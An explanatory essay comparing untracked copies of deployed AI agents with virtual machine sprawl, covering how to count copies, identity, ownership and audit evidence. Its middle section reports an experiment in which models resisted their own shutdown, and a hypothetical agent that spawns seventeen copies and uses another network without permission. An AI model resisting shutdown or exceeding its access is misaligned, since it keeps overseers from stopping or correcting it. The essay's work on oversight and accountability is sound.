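# Untracked copies of deployed AI agents, compared with virtual machine sprawl

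## Virtual machines, AI agents and the need for a count

A virtual machine (VM) is a complete computer simulated in software. Programs run on it as they would on a physical computer, but its whole state fits in a file, and whoever has the file can copy it, send it elsewhere or delete it. Companies adopted virtual machines quickly in the 2000s, and many later could not say how many they had. This is usually called virtual machine sprawl, which *What is VM sprawl?*, an IBM explainer by Powell and Smalley, defines as excessive and uncontrolled growth in the number of virtual machines.

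An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses tools such as a web browser, a mailbox or a company database to carry out a task. Companies can start, move and end many copies of the same agent without anyone keeping a record. A forgotten copy may keep sending messages and spending money, whereas a forgotten virtual machine may do nothing. Nobody can stop the copy, correct it or answer for it without knowing that it exists. Whether the history of virtual machines can help predict how many agent copies will be forgotten depends on how the two technologies work.

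### One server becomes ten

A company might run an online shop on one physical server. An administrator installs a hypervisor, software that runs virtual machines and divides the server's processor, memory and disk among them. The administrator then sets up the shop inside a virtual machine, which is stored as a file or folder. *Guide to Security for Full Virtualization Technologies* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Hoffman, 2011), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this file or folder an image. The image contains the operating system, the applications and the virtual hardware. It is often many gigabytes in size and can be moved between computers like any other file.

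A colleague wants a test version of the shop, so the administrator copies the image and starts the copy. The developers ask for four more, the sales team wants two for demonstrations, and the administrator makes two spares, bringing the total to ten, including the original. Scarfone and colleagues report that creating an image often takes just a few minutes. At five minutes each, the nine copies take 45 minutes. Nine physical servers would have required a purchase order, a delivery and days of setup. Garfinkel and Rosenblum wrote in *When Virtual is Harder than Real* (2005) that setup time and the equipment budget limit the number of physical machines, whereas the number of virtual machines can grow in proportion to the available storage.

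A snapshot is the saved state of a virtual machine at one moment, including the contents of its memory. It lets the administrator suspend the shop in the evening and resume it the next morning where it left off. The administrator can also resume the same snapshot more than once. Garfinkel and Rosenblum compare the life of a physical machine to a straight line and that of a virtual machine to a tree, since any saved point can fork into any number of branches. Going back to an earlier point can restore security flaws, passwords and user accounts that somebody had already removed.

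Live migration moves a running virtual machine to another physical host while its users stay connected. *Live Migration of Virtual Machines* (2005) describes a system that Clark, Fraser and colleagues built for Xen, an open-source hypervisor. The system reserves room on the new host and copies the machine's memory there while the machine keeps running. It then copies whatever has changed, in several rounds. Finally, it pauses the machine, sends the remainder, waits for the new host to confirm that it has a complete copy, and resumes the machine there. A server running a standard web benchmark was unavailable for 210 milliseconds, and a server for the video game Quake 3 for 60 milliseconds. During the pause, both hosts briefly hold a complete suspended copy, and the number of machines stays the same only because the old host then deletes its own.

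By evening the company has ten virtual machines on two hosts. Counting the running ones is easy where the administrator knows the hosts, since each hypervisor has the full current state of every machine it controls. This count leaves out images stored on disks and laptops, and machines on any host that nobody thought to check. Identifying each machine's owner is even harder. Garfinkel and Rosenblum note that an organisation can identify a physical computer informally, by its network address, its user's name and an office number. But a virtual machine often picks a random network address, changes hosts, and may pass from user to user "much like a popular shell script".

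### What happens when a copy of an agent starts

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as a large language model in a loop. The model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. The model itself only produces output. Ordinary software called the harness turns that output into actions and feeds the results back to the model. The harness can also hold an action until a person approves it. Further software, called the scaffold, supplies tools, memory and access to services.

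The online shop might use an agent to answer complaints. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, finds that the parcel is lost, pays a refund if its permissions allow that amount, and replies. The agent design is the reusable configuration of model, instructions, tools and permissions. Each running instance is a copy, with its own task, working memory and access to tools. If fifty customers write at once, the shop may have fifty copies running from one design.

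Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sells a service for running AI agents. Its *Claude Managed Agents overview* distinguishes the "agent", which is the design, from the "session", which is the running copy. According to Anthropic's *Start a session*, the customer's software starts a copy by sending one request that names an agent and an environment, the place where the copy will run. The service reads the agent's stored configuration, using the latest version unless the request names an older one, and opens a session with its own identifier and history. It also begins to prepare a sandbox, a closed-off computer in which the copy can run commands and edit files. If the request includes a first message, the copy starts work at once. Otherwise, the session waits for one.

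From then on, the harness sends the conversation so far to the model, carries out any tool call the model returns, and sends the result with the next request. Many copies of an agent can share one model, which its provider hosts and customers reach over a metered connection, so a new copy consists of little more than a configuration, a history and a sandbox.

That sandbox is often itself a virtual machine. On the agent service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, every session runs in its own small virtual machine. AWS's *microVMs* describes a newer version of the platform that prepares the agent once, takes a snapshot and restores it for each new instance, with no administrator involved. AWS also offers small virtual machines that suspend when a user leaves a coding session idle. InfoQ (2026) reports that they save the contents of memory and disk and later resume with installed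 packages and working files intact. Google's managed agents run in isolated Linux sandboxes with files that persist between turns, according to Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment*. Other agents run in containers, which are lighter partitions that share the host's operating system, or as ordinary programs on a laptop.

Counting the virtual machines that agents run on would therefore miss some agents, and it can also miscount others. AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents* says that a session remains valid after its virtual machine shuts down, and that the next request with the same identifier starts a new machine. Whether the agent on the new machine is the same copy or another one depends on how a copy is defined.

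A copy can also start without a person present. Anthropic's service can launch agents on a recurring schedule, and Reid and colleagues note that commercial coding agents already start their own worker agents to handle parts of a task in parallel.

### The routine jobs of IT asset management

IT asset management is the practice of finding, recording, licensing, checking and retiring an organisation's hardware and software. For *IT Asset Management*, a NIST guide for banks and other financial firms, Stone, Irrechukwu and colleagues (2018) built a working example in a laboratory and followed assets through it from arrival to disposal.

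Staff first have to find out what is there. In the laboratory, sensors watched the network for machines missing from the records, and small programs on the known machines reported their software. Staff then give each asset a serial number and enter its location, configuration and owner in a database. To check its licences, a company next has to compare the software it has installed with the software it has paid for. The international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — IT asset management* (2017), calls for controls against having too few or too many licences. It adds controls on the duplication and distribution of software, because the general standard for managing assets was written mainly for physical equipment and had few provisions for things that people can copy.

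The fourth job, reconciliation, means comparing independent records of the same assets and investigating where they disagree. The standard names financial records in particular. If the accounts show payments for twelve servers and the asset database lists ten, somebody has to find the other two. At the end of an asset's life, staff retire it by removing its data, deleting its register entry and taking the equipment away.

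Virtual machines already fit into this scheme, at least on a small scale. In one of the laboratory's scenarios, the asset management system receives a message whenever a virtual machine moves between physical servers, checks the move against company policy and raises an alert if the policy forbids it. Stone and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reproduce the size of a real financial company.

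The Center for Internet Security (CIS) makes the inventory the first of its recommended security controls and explains why: "Enterprises cannot defend what they do not know they have." CIS (2025) describes organisations that struggle to keep the inventory current because they connect and retire devices all the time, while some equipment drops out of view and then reappears.

### Four tasks that need a count

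If the shop's complaints agent starts paying refunds to fraudsters, the shop will want to stop every copy. Anthropic and AWS both let customers halt a running session, but the customer has to specify which one, so the shop needs a list of sessions. It also needs to know the total, because confirmation that forty copies have stopped isn't enough if forty-three were running.

Stopping the copies does not fix their design. Reid and colleagues warn that when many instances come from one specification, they all repeat any flaw in it, and a corrected version may not reach copies already running. On the newer AWS platform, sessions that started from the old snapshot continue until they end, which can take up to eight hours. If the shop corrects the agent at noon, faulty copies could still be paying refunds at eight in the evening. Anthropic's customers can also pin new sessions to an older version,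 which is useful for a cautious rollout but means that copies started after the correction can still have the fault. The shop therefore needs to know how many copies are running on each version.

The next morning somebody asks who was responsible for a particular refund. Reid and colleagues say an identifiable party should answer for each agent's actions, the business process it carries out and the limits on it. AWS destroys the virtual machine and wipes its memory when a session's computing time ends, so finding that party requires a record that outlasts the copy. Anthropic's service attaches the underlying agent's identifier and version to each session, even when a customer has changed the configuration for that session alone. This identifies a design, but not necessarily a person. AWS tells customers that it does not enforce links between sessions and users, and that they should maintain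 those links in their own systems.

A limit on each copy is most likely to give false comfort when the goal is to cap total activity. Anthropic lets a customer set a spending ceiling when creating a session, and its documentation gives $1.25 as an example. A thousand copies with that ceiling can spend about $1,250, or slightly more because the request that crosses the ceiling still runs to completion. These ceilings limit the total only if something also limits the number of copies. AWS leaves the maximum number of sessions per user to the customer's own software, and Anthropic's customers cannot add a budget to a session that began without one. Capping the total therefore requires a count before each new copy starts, whereas a list drawn up the following week would be enough for tracing.

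### The argument from virtual machines to agents

The case for expecting agents to repeat the history of virtual machines has four premises:

1. Virtual machines are cheap to copy, move and delete.
2. That is why companies lost track of a sizeable share of them.
3. Agents are at least as cheap to copy, move and delete.
4. Nothing else makes agents easier to count.

So a similar or larger share of agent copies will run unaccounted for, meaning that some party who needs to know about them lacks a record of them, a responsible person to contact, or a way to stop them.

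The conclusion is about a share, and the same share could represent far more agent copies than virtual machines. For example, a tenth of 200 virtual machines is 20, while a tenth of 20,000 agent copies is 2,000.

The second premise covers both how many virtual machines companies lost track of and why. If the causes had little to do with cheap copying, such as staff turnover or the lack of any incentive to switch machines off, then the cheapness of agents would predict much less. "Cheap" in the first and third premises has to cover time, skill and permission as well as money. The fourth premise is the broadest, since it excludes the possibility that any feature of agents, from the metered bill for model requests to the time limit on a session, might leave a usable record as a by-product. One such record would defeat the argument, even if the other three premises were true, if it covered every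 copy and named an owner and a way to stop it.

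## What counts as one copy, and when it is unaccounted for

To estimate what share of running agent copies are unaccounted for, one has to know what counts as a single copy and who has lost track of it. Virtual machines are easier to count because a hypervisor lists each running machine separately. When a company reports how many agents it has, it may be counting its agent designs, the places where it uses them, the accounts they log in with, the copies running at that moment, or the replicas of the model behind them.

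### Five counts of one company's agents

Suppose the online shop has grown into a retail group with 40 agent designs, including one for complaints and one for reordering stock. Departments in several countries have set up these designs with their own settings and data, for a total of 120 deployments. The deployments reach the payment system, the mailboxes and the warehouse database through 15 shared service accounts, which are accounts for software rather than people. On the busiest afternoon of the year, 2,400 copies run at once. The group's model provider has reserved eight replicas of the model for them, each a full set of the model's files loaded onto chips.

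| Unit | Number | Average copies per unit at peak | Task that needs this count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designs | 40 | 60 | Correcting a fault at its source |
| Deployments | 120 | 20 | Finding the manager responsible |
| Credentialed identities (here, service accounts) | 15 | 160 | Granting and withdrawing access |
| Running copies | 2,400 | 1 | Stopping agents and confirming that they have stopped |
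| Model replicas | 8 | 300 | Planning capacity and cost |

The group could truthfully report 8 agents or 2,400. The choice of unit also changes the share that is unaccounted for. If the group's records omit one of its 40 designs, it has lost track of 2.5% of its designs. If that design is the complaints agent, with 600 copies running at peak, it has also lost track of 25% of its copies.

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID service gives agents their own accounts. In an example from its documentation, a company has one "blueprint", or design, for a sales assistant, and five sales teams each deploy it. Each deployment gets its own identity, which can have a sponsor, the person or group accountable for the agent. Under this model, the retail group would have 120 identities instead of 15. With only 15, a fraudulent refund logged under one account could have come from any of about eight deployments. Separate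 identities still don't show how many copies are running, since an account looks the same whether fifty copies are using it or none. Microsoft also says that one of its main activity logs records agent identities as ordinary applications, so an administrator has to compare it with the sign-in records to tell agents from other applications.

Model replicas are the poorest guide to the number of agents, because each replica serves many copies. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a DeepSeek model running on 12 machines with eight chips each, where each machine generated about 22,300 tokens, or word fragments, per second. If 300 copies shared one machine's output, each would get about 74 tokens per second, far faster than anyone reads. The test used inputs of 2,000 tokens, and agents often have much longer histories, so the real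 figure would probably be lower. The eight replicas could also stay loaded overnight while the number of copies fell from 2,400 to 24.

### Hard cases

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses a unit much like the copy, called an instance, which it defines as a user plus a history of interaction. One customer's chat session is therefore one instance. The paper defines it this way because earlier events in a session affect how the agent behaves later, while events in somebody else's session normally do not, unless the two agents interact or share something such as a bank account. This suggests that, in doubtful cases, there are two copies if somebody could stop one agent and the other would carry on from its own history.

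In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household in 2030 whose AI agent offers to speed up the internet connection and starts seventeen copies of itself. Some of them consult another company's model, while a group of small open-weight agents examines nearby routers. Three months later, the FBI visits because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Arbel and colleagues ask whether the original and its seventeen copies are one agent or eighteen. By the test above, they count as eighteen copies if each can continue without the others. Stopping only the original might then leave seventeen running.

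Forking a conversation also produces two copies, even though they share everything up to the fork. If a technician forks the complaints agent's session after it has promised a refund but before it has paid, both copies have the promise in their history, and the customer may be paid twice. Chan and colleagues treat the branches as separate instances and recommend linking each to its ancestor, because an incident in the shared history may affect how both behave. They also count a new instance whenever a user asks a chatbot to regenerate an answer. That is too broad for an inventory of running copies, because if the user abandons the first answer, there is no running copy to stop.

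A paused session counts as one copy, even though it isn't running. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest that it keep its identifier when it resumes, because its earlier history still matters. By the same reasoning, when an AWS session outlasts its virtual machine and continues on a new one, the new machine is running the same copy if it receives the old history and a new copy if it starts blank. Resuming a saved session twice produces two copies. The retail group should list paused copies separately because they can resume. If it stopped all 2,400 running copies to deal with a fault while 600 others were paused, those 600 could still resume with the fault.

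An agent may also start a sub-agent that runs another company's model. vLLM (2026), an open-source project for serving models, describes sub-agents that either fork from the parent's context or start fresh, and return their results to the parent before it gives its final answer. Either kind is a separate copy while it runs, whichever model it uses, and the parent's provider may have no record of it. But if the complaints agent sends a single request to an outside model to translate a letter, and that model only returns text, the agent has used a tool and there is still one copy.

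The number of chips does not affect the count either. In the largest installations, according to vLLM, a request that starts on one chip may need processing on any other chip in the group. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) repeats the philosopher David Chalmers's example of a conversation whose successive steps run in New York, Texas and California, and adds that one chip can process many conversations in parallel. Operators sometimes keep a conversation in one place for efficiency. vLLM's *DeepSeek R1* explains how to send each conversation back to whichever of eight parallel workers already holds its earlier text, but the conversation would be the same copy on any of the eight.

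Philosophers count these systems for a different purpose, to decide which of them, if any, has a mind. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that people talk to virtual entities tied to threads of conversation. A thread continues even if the service switches to another model partway through, and it makes sense for an inventory, too, to count the copy before and after the switch as one. Beckmann and Butlin consider three views the strongest. On one, the mind lies in a model's activity within a single conversation. On another, that conversation is divided between two minds if the model's character changes radically. On the third, a single "helpful assistant" mind could be present on every server that runs the model, so the group's 2,400 copies might all belong to one mind. Beckmann and Butlin accept that perhaps no one answer will prove clearly correct.

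The retail group can leave this question open. A copy whose character has changed still has the same history and the same mailbox, and somebody still has to be able to stop it. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) considers measuring total computation instead of counting individuals, which are hard to count when they can be cloned or forked. Such a total would show whether activity was growing, but a manager could not use it to find the copy that was paying fraudsters.

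### Tying actions to people, and telling agents apart

Even a complete list of copies may not show who is responsible for them. Arbel and colleagues distinguish between thin and thick identity. Thin identity ties each action of an AI system to a human who can answer for it. Thick identity divides AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can impose consequences on the agents themselves.

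In the story about the internet connection, thin identity is already missing. The records show that something calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved one of the connections, but nobody claims that agent, and the small agents that examined the routers no longer exist. Arbel and colleagues think that people will often have reason to obscure their links to the agents they use, since they risk liability for what those agents do. The name in the records is also weak evidence because, as Chan and colleagues point out, an attacker can put any system's name in a request.

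The retail group could achieve thin identity without telling every copy apart. If one manager answers for all 20 copies in a deployment, an investigator who traces a refund to that deployment has found the responsible person. Tracing it to a shared service account is not enough, because eight managers may use that account.

Arbel and colleagues argue that thin identity will not be sufficient, because people cannot foresee or supervise every decision their agents make. They compare this with employment, where an employer may be liable for an employee's crime, but the law also punishes the employee, who is often best placed to prevent it. To do the same with AI systems, the law would have to punish the right one. Arbel and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna for Betty's acts will not deter Betty, so the law has to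 treat them as two agents. But if each is happy as long as either succeeds, punishing only one achieves nothing, and the law should treat them as one. By this reasoning, eighteen copies with a common goal might be a single agent, while two copies of the same design with rival goals would be separate agents.

This way of counting depends on knowing a system's goals, which outsiders have to infer from its behaviour, and two copies can behave alike for different reasons. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, on whether models would interfere with their own shutdown. The models that already resisted did so more often when the prompt said that the machine held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models care about what happens to their copies. But the added sentence also told the models that they would never run again,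 so the wording may explain the result as much as any settled goal does.

Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation, to supply both kinds of identity. Thin identity is enough for routine asset management, because the group can find, stop and correct a copy without knowing whether it shares its goals with other copies. Thick identity would matter if copies acted to keep one another running, because the group might then have to stop them all together.

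### Unaccounted for, and to whom

A copy is unaccounted for, from the standpoint of a party that needs to know about it, if it is unlisted, unowned or unreachable. An unlisted copy is missing from that party's records. An unowned copy appears in the records, but no one is named as responsible for it. An unreachable copy is one the party cannot stop, perhaps because it runs on an employee's laptop or in a supplier's account.

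Adding up the three totals can count some copies twice, since an unreachable copy may also be unlisted or unowned. Suppose the retail group has no record of 120 of its 2,400 copies and lists another 180 without an owner. It cannot stop 60 copies, 20 of which are among those 300. The number unaccounted for is then 120 + 180 + 60 − 20 = 340, or about 14%. A survey covering only missing records would give 5%.

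The answer also depends on who is asking. The model provider needs to be able to act against misuse of its model, while the deploying company is responsible for its agents' work. The cloud host needs to be able to shut down a machine that is attacking others. A regulator may need to know only which company is in charge, or may want details of agents in certain high-risk roles. A regulator whose duties don't require a list of the group's 2,400 copies has not lost track of them just because it lacks one.

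One party may have a full record of a copy that another knows nothing about. Suppose a developer in a company's marketing department uses the company's account with a model provider to start an agent that watches competitors' prices around the clock. The developer tells nobody and leaves in March. The provider has the session's identifier, history and usage record, and could stop the agent at once. The company pays the bill for the whole account without noticing that it includes the agent's requests. The copy is therefore listed and reachable for the provider but unlisted for the company. Even the provider may not be able to identify the agent's owner, because its records lead only to the company's account. If the provider rents its machines, the cloud host may know only that one of the provider's virtual machines is busy.

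Conversely, if the retail group downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers, the group may have a complete list of copies while the model's developer has none. Chan and colleagues explain that even the provider of a hosted model cannot detect every new instance. A customer can use its own software to combine the outputs of two sessions into a third system, and the provider would have a record of only the two sessions. Information can also be lost between suppliers. A provider might sell access to a software firm that builds a customer-service agent and sells it to the retail group. The group may then depend on the software firm to tell it which system it is using and how many copies there are.

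### Tracking authority instead of copies

One objection is that copies are the wrong thing to count. Companies control what a web server is allowed to do without keeping a register of every process on it, and they could treat agents the same way. Arbel and colleagues base their proposal on this principle. The agent in charge gives each helper a digital token with limited permissions, so that one may inspect network settings without changing them and another may approve purchases of up to $100. A bank that receives a request checks whether the token covers it, and doesn't need to know whether two requests came from the same agent. Investigators can trace the token back to a human owner, and the whole scheme works "without requiring us to count or track the AI entities receiving authority".

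A shared budget works well for money because it caps a group's total loss without a count of its copies. If all the copies drew on one account containing $5,000, with no overdraft, the group could lose at most $5,000. If each copy had its own spending ceiling instead, calculating the maximum loss would require knowing how many copies there were.

Stopping a fault is harder. Suppose the 20 copies in one deployment start telling customers that a recalled heater is safe. The group could withdraw the copies' service account, but about 140 copies from other deployments use the same account and would also lose access. Separate identities would avoid this. Microsoft's customers can also disable a blueprint, which blocks logins for every identity created from it. But this doesn't shut down the copies, which may continue any work that doesn't require a new login.

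Chan and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with an agent that malfunctions across many websites. One site can revoke the agent's token and block its network address, but the agent can still go to other sites. To shut it down, somebody has to recognise that complaints from different sites concern the same instance, and then find whoever is running it. Correcting an agent is difficult for the same reason. A copy with the wrong information about the heater in its working memory may keep repeating it until somebody corrects or ends that copy, and a new spending limit won't change that information.

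The longer copies last, the more the group needs a list of them. If 2,400 copies are running at any time and each lasts five minutes, the group starts about 480 a minute, and a list would be out of date almost immediately. It would be easier to block new copies and wait five minutes for the old ones to finish. But if 100 of the 2,400 run for weeks, the group needs to know where each of those is and how to stop it.

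## How many virtual machines companies lost track of, and why

Garfinkel and Rosenblum linked easy copying to lost machines in 2005, when many companies were still adopting virtual machines. They argued that most organisations had built their security on the assumption that the number, location and configuration of their machines would change slowly and under somebody's control. Virtual machines broke that assumption because budgets and setup time no longer limited their number. Garfinkel and Rosenblum expected users to keep several or even dozens of machines for tests, demonstrations, or a program that their usual operating system couldn't run. Administrators still did some of the patching and configuration by hand, and every extra machine would add to that work.

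The number of virtual machines did become large. *The SAP Cloud Infrastructure Dataset* (Uhlig, Braun and Wählisch, 2025) describes one region of the cloud run by the business software company SAP, where about 48,000 virtual machines ran on roughly 1,800 physical hosts, or about 27 per host. But a company with more machines does not necessarily lose track of a larger share of them, and Garfinkel and Rosenblum gave no counts of lost machines.

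### The dispute over whether sprawl was real

The first figures came from companies that sold software for managing virtual machines. At the Interop trade show in Las Vegas in 2008, David Lynch of Embotics, one of these vendors, described a customer that had more than 5,000 virtual machines and suspected it no longer needed many of them. According to the trade publication ARN, the customer's IT staff shut machines down and waited to see whether anyone would "yell". Few users noticed, and 70% of the machines turned out to be obsolete. This was a single customer chosen by the vendor, and the test may have counted some machines as obsolete that were needed only occasionally, such as for the accounts department's work in December.

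Another vendor, F5, replied the same week in a blog post, *Virtual Server Sprawl*, that nobody had real numbers. Surveys counted the IT departments that had adopted virtual machines, 37% in one case, but didn't show whether each department had one machine or a hundred. F5 also objected that the warnings always began with users discovering how easy copying was. It said users might well start machines on their desktops or on test systems, but the IT department strictly controlled production, meaning the systems that the business runs on. F5 compared the alarm to a 2005 prediction that office workers would soon build their own business applications by drag and drop, which had not happened in production either.

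F5 was right about the numbers, and they had hardly improved by the end of 2009. Virtualization Review's *Victory over Virtual Sprawl?* examined an Embotics white paper that estimated a typical company with 150 virtual machines had between $50,000 and $150,000 tied up in redundant ones. The columnist called this Embotics's "best guess" and listed six other vendors selling similar products. VMware later wrote that many companies estimated that 10% or more of computing resources went to inactive or abandoned machines and applications. The vendors' figures ranged from 10% to 70%, but they measured different things.

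The white paper identified one way a virtual machine can become unlisted. To retire a machine in VMware's management software, an administrator had to remove it from the inventory and then delete its files. If the administrator stopped after the first step, the complete machine remained on the disk but no longer appeared in the software.

### Koomey and Taylor's measurements

*Zombie/Comatose Servers Redux* (Koomey and Taylor, 2017) provided a much larger count. It used anonymised data from TSO Logic, whose software finds and monitors servers. The sample covered eleven data centre sites, four of which had been in an earlier study by Koomey and Taylor. Koomey's summary, *Our newest work on comatose/zombie servers, out this week*, gives the sample's size as more than 16,000 physical servers and 32,000 virtual machines.

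The software took readings every five minutes and combined them into 15-minute intervals. It marked each interval as active or inactive based on network traffic, users, connections, and processor or memory use. Koomey and Taylor called a machine active if at least 5% of its intervals were active, idle if some, but fewer than 5%, were active, and comatose if it had no activity for six months or more.

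| Machines | Year of data | Share comatose |
|---|---|---|
| Physical servers, five original sites | 2014 | about 30% |
| Physical servers, seven new sites | 2015 | 23% |
| The two groups above combined | 2014 and 2015 | about 25% |
| Physical servers, the four original sites that stayed in the study | 2014 | 34% |
| The same four sites, after managers had seen the data | 2015 | 8% |
| Physical servers, all eleven sites | 2015 | about 20% |
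| Virtual machines, all eleven sites | 2015 | about 30% |

The fall from 34% to 8% took a year. Managers at the four sites learned from TSO Logic's data how many of their servers were doing nothing, and they acted on it. Some sites also added servers that year, which lowers the share even if nobody removes any, but growth alone could explain the fall only if the sites had more than quadrupled in size. Koomey and Taylor give no comparable before-and-after figure for virtual machines.

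The 30% for virtual machines and the 25% for physical servers, which are usually compared, come from different sets of data. Koomey and Taylor wanted the 25% to represent companies that had taken no action, so they used the 2014 figures for the original sites. The 30% comes from all eleven sites in 2015, including the four that had already cleaned up. The figure for physical servers across those eleven sites was about 20%, so the gap is about ten percentage points rather than five. Part of that gap may exist because managers removed physical servers but left their virtual machines alone.

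The physical total includes the hosts that run virtual machines, and only about 10% of those were comatose. The share among ordinary servers, which each run one operating system, must therefore have been above 20%. These servers are the closest physical equivalent of virtual machines, and comparing the two narrows the gap again. Their comatose shares were probably fairly close, with the share somewhat higher among virtual machines.

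These findings all come from one vendor's tool and a small number of sites whose owners had chosen to use it. Koomey and Taylor advise caution until larger samples exist. They also say that the six months contained 5,760 intervals of 15 minutes, but that many intervals make only 60 days, and six months would contain about 17,500. The number may be a mistake, but if the data covered only 60 days, some of the comatose machines may have been ones that a company uses once a quarter.

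### Inactive machines and unlisted machines

The 30% figure for comatose machines is only a rough proxy for the share that companies had lost track of. TSO Logic's software could detect all 32,000 virtual machines in the sample, and the companies may have had many of the comatose ones in their records, with an owner's name attached. Some companies deliberately keep a spare machine idle in case the main one fails. Conversely, a machine that appears in nobody's records may be busy all day.

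Researchers at IBM came closer to measuring abandonment by asking the people who used the machines. *Identifying Resources for Cloud Garbage Collection*, by Shen, Young and colleagues, examined 51 machines belonging to eight owners in the private cloud of IBM's research division. After several rounds of checking, the owners and researchers agreed that 18 of the 51, or 35%, did no productive work. The owners had at first described eight of those 18 as productive and one productive machine as unproductive, so a simple survey would have reported 11 unproductive machines, or 22%. Several owners changed their answers only after the researchers showed them what was running on their machines, so a register listing an owner for every machine would not have revealed the problem.

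In *iCSI*, Kim, Zeng and colleagues (2017) ran a larger test on 750 virtual machines in the same division. Every four hours for four weeks, a script on each machine recorded its programs, logins, network connections and resource use. A classifier sorted the machines into active and inactive, and the researchers compared the results with what users told them. The researchers report 278 inactive machines, or 37%. The classifier wrongly marked 47 active machines as inactive, and about a fifth of the machines it marked as active were inactive.

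Activity was a poor guide to whether anyone needed a machine. Virus scans and automatic updates can keep a forgotten machine busy, while editing text on a machine uses almost no processing power. Kim and colleagues also tried a strict rule that counted a machine as inactive only if it had not restarted for six months, had no logins for three months, ran no significant programs and had no outside connections. In a sample of 70 machines, this rule identified only 5% to 7% of the inactive ones. Koomey and Taylor's definition is also strict, so their 30% may leave out abandoned machines that were still running scans. It may also include spare machines that a company wanted to keep.

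The two IBM studies have authors in common and cover a research division, where people start many experiments, so the shares they report may be higher than those of an ordinary company. Later papers often repeat a 30% figure without new evidence. In *HERO vs. Zombie*, for example, Elinav, Moshinky and colleagues write that up to 30% of virtual machines in a cloud may be abandoned, but they take the number from an earlier paper. They had no access to a live data centre and tested their own detection tool on 33 machines in a laboratory.

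Newer datasets are far larger, but they measure how much of their capacity virtual machines use, not how many have been abandoned. *Coach* (2025) studies unused capacity with records of more than a million virtual machines on Microsoft's Azure cloud over two weeks in May 2024. Uhlig and colleagues report that more than 80% of virtual machines in SAP's cloud used less than 70% of their allotted processing power. By that standard, a machine running at 60% all day is underused, even though nobody has abandoned it.

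The SAP data are more useful as an example of good records. Every request for a new machine passes through one interface and into one database, and SAP's monitoring also records when a machine moves, changes size or disappears. SAP can therefore list all 48,000 machines, including those that lasted only minutes. But it does not look inside its customers' machines, so it cannot tell which ones a customer has forgotten. SAP can still list and reach such a machine, though the customer may have no record of it.

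### Audits that looked for unlisted machines

The US Treasury's inspector general checked virtual machine records at the Fiscal Service, the bureau that handles much of the federal government's payments and collections, because it had more virtual machine hosts than any other part of the department. Treasury OIG's *Fiscal Service's Management of Virtual Servers Needs Improvement* (2015) reports that the bureau had several partial lists instead of one inventory. Staff had compiled them from management software, printouts, spreadsheets and, in some cases, "the partial recollection of system administrators". The lists contained errors and often lacked a machine's purpose, owner and host.

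The auditors could not establish whether the lists covered every virtual server, so the audit gives no percentage. This problem is common, because a company can calculate the share of machines missing from its lists only after finding them. The audit weakens F5's argument that strict control in production would prevent sprawl, because the Fiscal Service used these servers for government business. The servers that the auditors sampled had their security controls in place, although the bureau did not know how many servers it had.

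*Improvements Are Needed to More … the Virtual Host Infrastructure Platform* (2021), an audit of the US tax agency by its inspector general, TIGTA, found that the agency's inventory did not accurately reflect all the physical servers that hosted virtual machines. Staff responded by classifying three servers as "administratively lost". The published version is heavily redacted and omits the totals, so readers can't tell what share of the servers this was. If three hosts were missing from an inventory, someone who used it to decide which hosts to check would miss about 80 virtual machines, at SAP's density of 27 per host.

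Organisations also lose track of things that nobody can copy, such as data centres. Auditors who visited 66 sites of the US Department of Veterans Affairs found 82 data centres, 62 of which the department had not reported to the White House budget office as required. They estimated that the whole department had 860 unreported data centres (MeriTalk, *Agency IG Estimates 860 Unreported Data Centers at VA*). Only the officials responsible for the central count had no record of them, since the people working there obviously knew they existed. The department's inspector general, VA OIG, found two reasons: nobody had told some of the data centre managers about the reporting rules, and the department had no effective way to check the reports it received.

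Other federal audits describe similar failures. The Interior Department's technology office did not know how many computers and servers were on its networks, according to Nextgov's *Interior Department Audit Spots Nearly 100,000 Software Vulnerabilities* (2016). MeriTalk reported that an audit covering 2024 found the Environmental Protection Agency had no documented procedure for checking that its inventory of information systems was complete. Neither finding concerns virtual machines in particular, which suggests that a poor inventory can have causes unrelated to easy copying.

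### Why the machines were forgotten

Elinav and colleagues describe three common ways that virtual machines get left behind. An administrator sets one up for an experiment and forgets to remove it. A team replaces a system but keeps the old version in case the new one fails, and the old version is still there long after the new one has proved stable. An employee leaves, and the remaining staff do not know what the machine is for and are afraid to switch it off.

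Cheap copying contributes most to the first two. Few teams would buy a server for an afternoon's experiment or keep a second one for years as a precaution. Computer Weekly's *How to combat VM sprawl* compares the problem to file storage. People sorted and deleted their files when disks were expensive, but now that storage is cheap they keep gigabytes they don't need. If virtual machines work the same way, low cost raises the share of forgotten machines as well as the total, because nobody has much reason to check. The article also attributes sprawl to a lack of control over who may create machines.

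Departing employees and the fear of switching something off are as much a problem with physical servers. The first premise is only half right here, because deleting a virtual machine takes a moment, but somebody first has to find out whether anyone needs it. Kim and colleagues warn that the owner of a wrongly terminated machine may permanently lose its data and settings. If IBM had deleted every machine that their classifier marked as inactive, it would have destroyed 47 that people were using. Leaving a machine alone is therefore safer for the individual administrator, even when it is wasteful for the company.

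Owners also generally have no strong reason to delete their machines at the right time, according to Kim and colleagues. A public cloud customer sees the cost of an unused machine on the bill, but an employee using the company's private cloud may never see a bill. Organisations similarly neglect leftovers that cost almost nothing, such as web addresses that still point to cloud resources they have given up, because no large bill reminds anyone to remove them. *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (2024) describes the monitoring of 1.5 million cloud assets used by large organisations, which began in January 2020. Attackers had taken over abandoned resources at hundreds of web domains belonging to governments, universities and companies.

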